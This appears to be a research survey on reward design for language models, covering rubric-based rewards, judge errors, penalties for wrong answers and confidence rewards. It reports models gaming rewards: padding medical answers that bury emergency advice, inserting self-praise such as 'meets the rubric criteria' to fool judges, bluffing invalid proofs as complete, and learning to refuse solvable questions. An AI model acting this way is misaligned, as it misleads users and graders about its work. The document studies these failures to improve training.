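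Milestones need as much care as tests for programs. A milestone should describe a result that the task needs, because one that requires a particular method penalizes agents that find another. The milestone "sent a message to a colleague" would also have given credit to the agent that wrote to the wrong person, while "has the location of the code" would not. The grader should check each milestone again at the end, because an agent can reach one and later undo it.

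Developers can also use milestones as training rewards, much as *FLARE* did with its step ratings for coding agents. *The Horizon Gap* warns that training and evaluation signals may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. If a developer trains and scores an agent on the same milestones, the score can rise without the agent finishing more tasks. Measuring the share of tasks completed within the rules would reveal this.

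## What models learn from rubrics with many criteria

A list of milestones is a short rubric. Developers use longer rubrics, often with twenty or thirty criteria, to train models on tasks that no program can check, such as answering medical questions. A model trained this way can learn to meet the criteria without helping the user.

### From checklist to reward

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give an example rubric for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. It has seven criteria, such as recommending five to eight hikes and giving each hike's duration in a fixed format. A judge reads the request, the answer and the rubric, then gives a reason and a yes or no for each criterion. The example answer meets six criteria and fails one, because the trail names are bold but not also italic and underlined. The seven verdicts can become a reward in several ways:

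| Reward | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing | 1 only if the answer meets all seven | 0 |
| Fraction of criteria | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Equal mix | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6/7 | 0.43 |

A weighted sum can also include negative weights for things the answer should avoid. The judge can instead read the whole checklist and give the answer a single score, for example from 1 to 10.

Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He et al. trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers. Training raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The trained judge is about as good as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723), but it still gets many verdicts wrong.

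### All-or-nothing reward on AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF is a benchmark of 1,645 prompts in which an answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each of the three rewards. The columns cover complex instructions in a single message, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt).

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier messages | System prompt | Reported average |
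| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Equal mix | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

All-or-nothing reward did best on average, but the results for the other two rewards look unreliable. The reported average for the equal mix is 55.7%, which repeats its first score, but its three scores average 52.8%. If those scores are right, the mix did slightly worse than the fractional reward. The first two scores for the fractional reward may also be swapped, since every other model in the paper does better on complex instructions than on earlier messages, though a swap would not change its average.

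The benchmark also favors all-or-nothing reward, because both count only answers that meet every criterion. He and colleagues acknowledge this match. They suggest that fractional reward is noisier, because the judge can be wrong about individual criteria. But the same mistakes affect all-or-nothing reward, because one wrong verdict can give a perfect answer a zero.

### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

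*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the weighted sum on criteria the model had not trained on. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 criteria, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both and agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other.

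Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady improvement. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 updates.

The model learned to write very long answers, averaging 11,700 characters instead of 3,000. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the emergency referral in a wordy answer. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911. When judges compared the medical answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model, which won 66% of the decided comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and 94% with GPT-5.6-luna.

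The incentive was visible before training, when the paper edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last two columns show rewards described below.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
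| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the two effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about six points under summed scoring. A developer can run this test with a few judge calls per case, long before the same problem appears in a training run.

### Was the sum really to blame?

Answer length, the most obvious alternative explanation, accounts for little of the result. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1, so the model did not become better at choosing what to include.

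The trained model scored lower than the untrained one regardless of the judge, but the size of the loss varied. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the score fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the loss was only 8.2 points, and the gain in coverage was much larger. Developers who evaluate a model with a judge closely related to the training judge may therefore miss much of the damage.

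In a test of the data, training the model to imitate high-scoring answers published with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model. The rubric data therefore doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. Imitation also matched the paper's own method on coverage, which makes it the best result in medicine, but scores on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points.

Two common remedies didn't help either. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the penalty worked mainly by preventing the model from learning.

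### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric, the paper's version of the compromise described earlier, applies all-or-nothing scoring within groups of criteria. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail.

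For example, one user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria for this question into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group, but it can still earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75%, because points in one group can make up for points lost in another. Each group inherits the weights of its criteria, so possible causes count twice as much as recognizing an emergency.

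The paper compared ProRubric with several variants, using the same medical questions throughout.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
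| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria so that every criterion in a group had to be met recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, without changing their wording. This is strong evidence that the aggregation rule caused part of the loss, but weaker evidence for strict grading, because partial credit within each group and a single overall score did about as well as ProRubric. In all the successful variants, the judge never scores a criterion on its own. The paper does not claim that hard conjunction is better.

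ProRubric's answers were still 9,800 characters long on average, and its appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's medical answers over ProRubric's in 80% of decided comparisons, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked them in only 33%. Adding material still raises the reward as long as it helps to complete another group of criteria.

Adding one criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user also raised appropriateness, from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. This test is less independent because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

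### Where the pattern was weaker

The paper describes separate models trained for science, dialogue and writing, and reports scores in all four domains for directness, fit to the user, lack of redundancy and honesty about uncertainty. These scores are on a different scale from the medical results above.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
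| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rewards, and the paper has no explanation for this. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model's answers when they saw no rubric, even though that model scored lower. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra detail in the trained model's answers to be worth the length.

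The science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming an item rarely earns credit. The model could still raise its score by adding correct but unrequested material. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little in science, so the wording mattered there as well. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the effect of the subject cannot be separated from the effect of rubric length.

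A long answer can help when a benchmark rewards broad coverage. On one such benchmark of research questions, the weighted-sum model scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric sometimes left out niche methods that the weighted-sum model listed.

### Gates, vetoes and item response models

Yu and colleagues' reward for questions about images combines the gate on essential criteria with a *veto*, which sets the reward to zero if the answer gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages. On three training sets, this method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. Several other parts of the method changed too, so the gain can't be credited to the gate.

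A gate suits their setting better than it suits the health, writing and law tasks where Lv and colleagues found hard gates harmful. The rubrics average about three criteria, and software checks most of these after a model extracts the relevant value from the answer. The judge grades 95% of individual criteria correctly, and it grades every criterion correctly for 87% of answers. The same judge would make a mistake on far more answers if each had thirty criteria.

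Vetoes work well for faults that no amount of good content should excuse. Under all-or-nothing reward, every criterion is a veto. If the reward is instead a sum of thirty equal criteria, failing an added criterion against repetitive text would lower the answer's score by only about 3%.

*Item response models*, which exam designers use to score tests, estimate an answer's overall quality θ from its verdicts. A common version gives the chance of meeting criterion i as

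$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

where $b_i$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. If an answer meets some criteria and fails others, the most likely value of θ satisfies

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=\sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$$

The verdicts $v_i$ affect the estimate only through the weighted sum on the left. If every criterion separates answers equally well, an answer that omits only the emergency referral gets the same estimate as one that omits only a reminder to drink water, even if one criterion is much harder to meet. This kind of model can identify uninformative criteria, but good parts of an answer can still make up for a fatal error unless the developer adds a gate.

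Finding uninformative criteria matters more under all-or-nothing scoring, because a criterion that every answer fails gives every answer a zero. If scores are summed instead, that criterion has no effect on the ranking. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels by asking for a figure from a specific guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six of the resulting criteria. When the model instead described a patient and his test results, 10 of 13 criteria separated the answers.

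### Credit for missing content

A judge can also give credit for something the answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

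To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion. They had GPT-5.5 remove the content that the criterion required but keep the general statements. For comparison, it also made versions that kept the required content but not the general statements. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
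| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the edits may have left traces of the required content, but the rates seem too high for that to explain them. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with these judges, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

One proposed remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. If an answer states a study's sample size but gets the number wrong, it scores well for content but poorly for satisfaction, so its score for that criterion is low. Removing the evidence checks, including a similar check on the whole answer, lowered results by 1.2 points on hard HealthBench questions and 2.6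 on a dental imaging benchmark.

MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training, and it beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison. But on the hard HealthBench questions, the smaller Qwen model scored lower with MetaRubric (13.0) than with Dr. GRPO (13.3), a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

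Judges may also fill gaps in an answer with information they already have. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on answers that contained some analysis but never stated a conclusion. The judge wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time when given neither the expected values nor the image, and 15.7% when given everything. Hiding the expected answer is a simple precaution for criteria that software can check afterwards.

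### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some models learn to include claims of success in the answers that the judge grades. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues saw answers with statements such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off at the end. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples as evidence, not measured rates.

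In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions, first to imitate answers by a stronger model that had seen the rubric, and then with reinforcement learning. After 600 updates, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers as containing mentions of the rubric or praise for their own correctness, structure or length. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

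One task was to derive a probability distribution from physics. An answer that got full marks contained statements that it presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". Another model wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648.

The habit may have started in the imitation stage, because the stronger model was told to maximize its rubric score. Wang and colleagues also tried a different first stage, in which the student wrote its own answers and learned from the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading barely changed the score. In their final comparison, the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer.

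### Padding and hedging

Rubrics can also reward *hedging*, which means covering several possibilities instead of committing to one. If a criterion gives credit for naming the right diagnosis, listing five diagnoses is more likely to earn it than choosing one. In QUBRIC, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by adding limits such as "answer in 2–3 sentences" to the questions. They don't report how often models hedged without the limits, so the benefit is unknown.

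They did observe padding when they trained a model on a reward model's overall score without a length penalty. Its answers became so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' limits, and its score on hard prompts from the benchmark ArenaHard fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, it reached 71.4. Padding can therefore arise under rewards that don't use rubrics or weighted sums.

QUBRIC rewrites broad questions to describe specific situations, then grades answers with a weighted average of criteria. Training this way raised the ArenaHard score from 71.0 to 76.5, while training on rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The rewritten questions have a narrower range of good answers, which leaves less room for irrelevant material. In the experiments on rewriting, the gap between the reward on training questions and the reward on held-out ones was also smaller, at 0.07 compared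 with about 0.3 for the original questions. A weighted average can evidently work when the questions are specific and the criteria state exactly what the answer must contain.

### The case for fractional reward

Mehta and colleagues argue for partial credit when rubrics are long. Their benchmark, ComplexConstraints, has 75 prompts, and its companion training set has 1,000, with 10 to 40 criteria each. In June 2026, the best model on the benchmark met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, and five of the 18 models did so on fewer than 5%. All-or-nothing reward would give most of a small model's answers a zero, whereas fractional reward scores an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria higher than one that meets 15.

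In one study, the reward is based on the fraction of required criteria met, with bonus and penalty criteria treated separately. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way raised the average share of criteria it met on held-out prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations. These gains are measured against the same model before training, so they don't show how it would have done with an all-or-nothing reward.

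Mehta and colleagues also warn that partial credit can reward confidently wrong answers, and they test each criterion for reliability. An expert grades a sample answer and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the expert defined the term more precisely. The same procedure should catch many judges that give credit for missing content.

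The disagreement with AdvancedIF is partly due to different measures. He and colleagues counted answers that met every criterion, while Mehta and colleagues' main result is the average share of criteria met, so each team's measure matched its preferred reward. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. QUBRIC's 84.2% on AdvancedIF is the share of individual criteria met, whereas GPT-5's 77.9% is the share of answers that met every criterion. With about 7.6 criteria per prompt, a model that met each one independently 84.2% of the time would meet all of them in only 27% of its answers.

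The model's success rate before training probably matters as well. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on 51.4% of AdvancedIF prompts. If its training prompts were about as hard, nearly every group of eight answers would contain both successes and failures. A small model that fully succeeds on 1% of long rubrics would rarely produce such a group. All-or-nothing reward could therefore be the better choice for Maverick but nearly useless for the small model.

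The tasks differ too. Most AdvancedIF criteria restate something the user asked for, so meeting one more criterion usually makes the answer better. The medical rubrics contain many optional details, and a model can earn points for including them while obscuring the advice that matters. The judges were also prepared differently. He and colleagues trained theirs on human verdicts, and Mehta and colleagues tested each criterion with the judge in advance, while the medical experiment used a general-purpose model to apply generated rubrics.

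To find out which difference matters most, a researcher could train the same model on the same prompts with each reward, once with short rubrics and once with long ones. The researcher would need to report the share of criteria met, the share of answers that meet them all, and experts' ratings of usefulness on criteria that neither reward had used.

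## Scoring doubt and incomplete answers

Suppose two models fail to prove the same theorem. One writes that it could not prove step 4. The other covers the gap with a confident sentence and presents the proof as complete. Pass/fail grading gives both answers zero, although the first shows readers where the problem is and the second may mislead them.

Bluffing therefore loses no points, and it gains them whenever the grader wrongly accepts a proof. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. At that rate, an invalid proof that looks complete scores 0.27 on average, while an honest admission scores 0.

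*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a coding agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

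### Models that claim success

In March 2025, models almost never admitted failure on hard proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) eventually tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

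Models have become far better at proofs since then, but newer ones still present invalid proofs as sound. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes problems where the statement to be proved is false. In one solution, o3-deep-research derived everything needed to disprove the statement, then asserted that it was true. On another problem, GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false but "proved" a different false one. *QED* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 often invented or misquoted theorems in research-level proofs when no separate program checked their citations.

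This shows that a grader can't take a claim of success as evidence. There was no comparison with models trained on a different reward, so we can't conclude that pass/fail rewards caused the bluffing.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, and stating this rule in the question. If the answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

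$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t. Giving t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

For a long answer, p has to be the chance that the *whole* answer is right. If a model is 99% sure of each of 50 independent steps, the compounding formula gives p = 60.5%. The table shows the expected score of that answer and the longest answer worth giving at 99% per step.

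| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 50 steps | Longest answer worth giving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 68 steps |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.58 | 28 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.95 | 10 steps |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that compared its confidence in each step with the threshold would answer in all three cases, since 99% is above 90%. A model would need about 99.4% confidence in each step for a 50-step answer to reach t = 0.75.

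The grader's errors also limit which thresholds work. A wrong proof that the grader accepts 26.7% of the time has a positive expected score if the threshold t is below 0.267. The threshold must therefore exceed the grader's false acceptance rate, even on the wrong proofs it accepts most often.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its responses under a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

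| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with precaution | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The precaution lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score under the penalty. A developer who chose by accuracy would reject the version that makes fewer errors. Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

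The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

Small models barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. A high rate of declining can therefore come from the wording of the instruction, so an evaluator has to vary the threshold to find out whether a model follows it.

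Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. This method asks the model whether its own answer is correct, converts the model's response into a probability using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if that probability exceeds t. It released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on a harder set, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining everything. A developer using this method on proofs would need labeled proofs of similar difficulty.

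### Training a model to refuse everything

Penalties for wrong answers are riskier in training than in evaluation. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, and scores 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Answering everything scores 0.05 − 2.85 = −2.8 on average, so the model can raise its average to 0 by refusing everything.

If a GRPO group contains three bluffs scored −3 and one refusal scored 0, the refusal gets an advantage of 1.73. Pass/fail scoring would give all four the same score and so produce no update. The penalty therefore provides a training signal even when every attempt fails, but that signal favors refusing. A model that learns to refuse before it can solve the problems will rarely produce the successes it could learn from.

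Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that refusal can spread to questions the model can answer. In their simplified model, all questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so penalties on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. Once the model refuses nearly everything, the reward has little effect on that decision. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model weakens at the same rate, so it doesn't pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress. In their experiments, within ten updates, language models stopped answering questions they could still solve, although one run with a larger model recovered late in training. The proof doesn't cover language models in general.

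GRPO can also change the threshold. If three of four responses are refusals and the fourth is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. A correct answer among three refusals gets +1.73. When answers are this rare, answering has a positive expected advantage if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

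*TIAR* (2026) makes declining worth less on questions the model often gets right. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, declining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This directly penalizes needless refusals. But the break-even point is still a 50% chance of being correct, because answering and declining both earn 0 on average there.

### Rewarding stated confidence

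A model can instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

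If the logarithmic score, another standard measure, replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative when p is below about 65%, so on hard questions the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They separately trained it on 15,000 math problems. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

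| Training questions and reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraphs, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Paragraphs, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Math, correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

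Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. The model trained on paragraphs with the correctness reward had a calibration error of 0.37, and prompting it to analyze its uncertainty lowered that only to 0.34. But on math, a separate model trained to predict whether answers were right had the same calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

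An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is also too large for strict thresholds, since answers stated with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time. For proofs, the model would learn the chance that the grader *accepts* its answer. GPT-5.5 has about a 29% chance of accepting a proof that has a 5% chance of being valid, so a model perfectly calibrated to that grader would state about 29%.

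Confidence rewards can also make a model decline almost every question. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B declined 3.1% of math questions before training, 99.9% after training with a logarithmic reward and 98.8% after training with a Brier reward. This would be expected if the reward for correctness is missing or too weak. Developers should track how many questions the model still answers, as well as its calibration.

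The main advantage of stated confidence is that users can apply their own thresholds. A mathematician looking for ideas may want to see a proof with a 20% chance of being right, while one who plans to build on the theorem may want 99%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model only one threshold. Stating the threshold in the prompt would solve this if models followed it, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one. Che and colleagues also recommend training the model to always report its confidence and applying a threshold only when the model is in use. Similarly, DeepSeekMath-V2 still gives an attempt, and its training rewards it for assessing that attempt honestly.

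### Full credit for a smaller claim

A model that can't prove a theorem may still have proved a smaller claim, such as a lemma, a special case, or that the theorem holds if one unproved step does. It could submit that claim instead, and the grader can then apply the same strict standard, giving credit only if everything the answer claims is right.

In training, this removes the main drawback of partial credit. If four answers score 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73. Here that answer is a correct proof of a smaller result, whereas under partial credit it might be a bluff with some sound steps. If another answer were a full proof scoring 1, the smaller proof's advantage would be −0.06, so training would no longer favor it.

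To make this possible, the answer has to separate what it proves from what it assumes. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that a proof-writing system should either derive each claim its argument depends on, support it with a source it has checked, or flag it as unverified. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) already rewards part of this. When it asks models to prove false statements, it gives 2 points to a model that says the statement is false or makes clear that its proof covers only a corrected or restricted version. Its judge ignores the quality of the proof, so a grader of smaller claims would have to check that too.

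The smaller claim must be useful by itself. Other mathematicians can reuse a lemma, and a reduction like Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann hypothesis shows which thirteen claims remain to be proved. A binary search that rejects lists of more than a billion items with a clear error message is useful to almost everyone, but a travel plan that gets the traveller only as far as the port is not useful by itself.

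The obvious way to game this reward is to make only trivial claims. Suppose t is 0.75, each step is 99% likely to be right, and a claim's score is its value multiplied by (p − t)/(1 − t).

| Submission | Expected score if every claim is worth 1 | Value set in advance | Expected score with that value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full theorem, 50 steps | −0.58 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Useful lemma, 10 steps | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
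| Trivial remark, 1 step | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

If every true claim earns full marks, a model can get them with a trivial remark. Setting the values in advance fixes that, but a lemma can still have a higher expected score than the theorem. If the lemma is worth 0.3, a model that is 78% sure of the full proof has an expected score of 0.12 for the theorem and 0.19 for the lemma, so it would submit only the lemma. Offering credit for the lemma thus raises the confidence needed to attempt the theorem from 75% to about 80%. A smaller value for the lemma reduces this effect but also gives the model less reason to report it.

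Conditional claims are easier to abuse. A model could assume a reworded version of the theorem and "derive" the theorem from it in one line. It could also assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Even Lean would accept both arguments, because they are true as conditional statements. An expert should therefore list the acceptable lemmas and assumptions, and the credit each earns, before seeing any answers. Unexpected claims can go to an expert for review instead of earning an automatic reward.

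None of these experiments trained a model with full credit for smaller claims, so it is unknown how often models would settle for a smaller claim instead of attempting a full solution. A developer who tries this should report full solutions, smaller claims, refusals and wrong answers separately. If smaller claims become more common and full solutions rarer, the model is probably settling for smaller claims on problems it could have solved.
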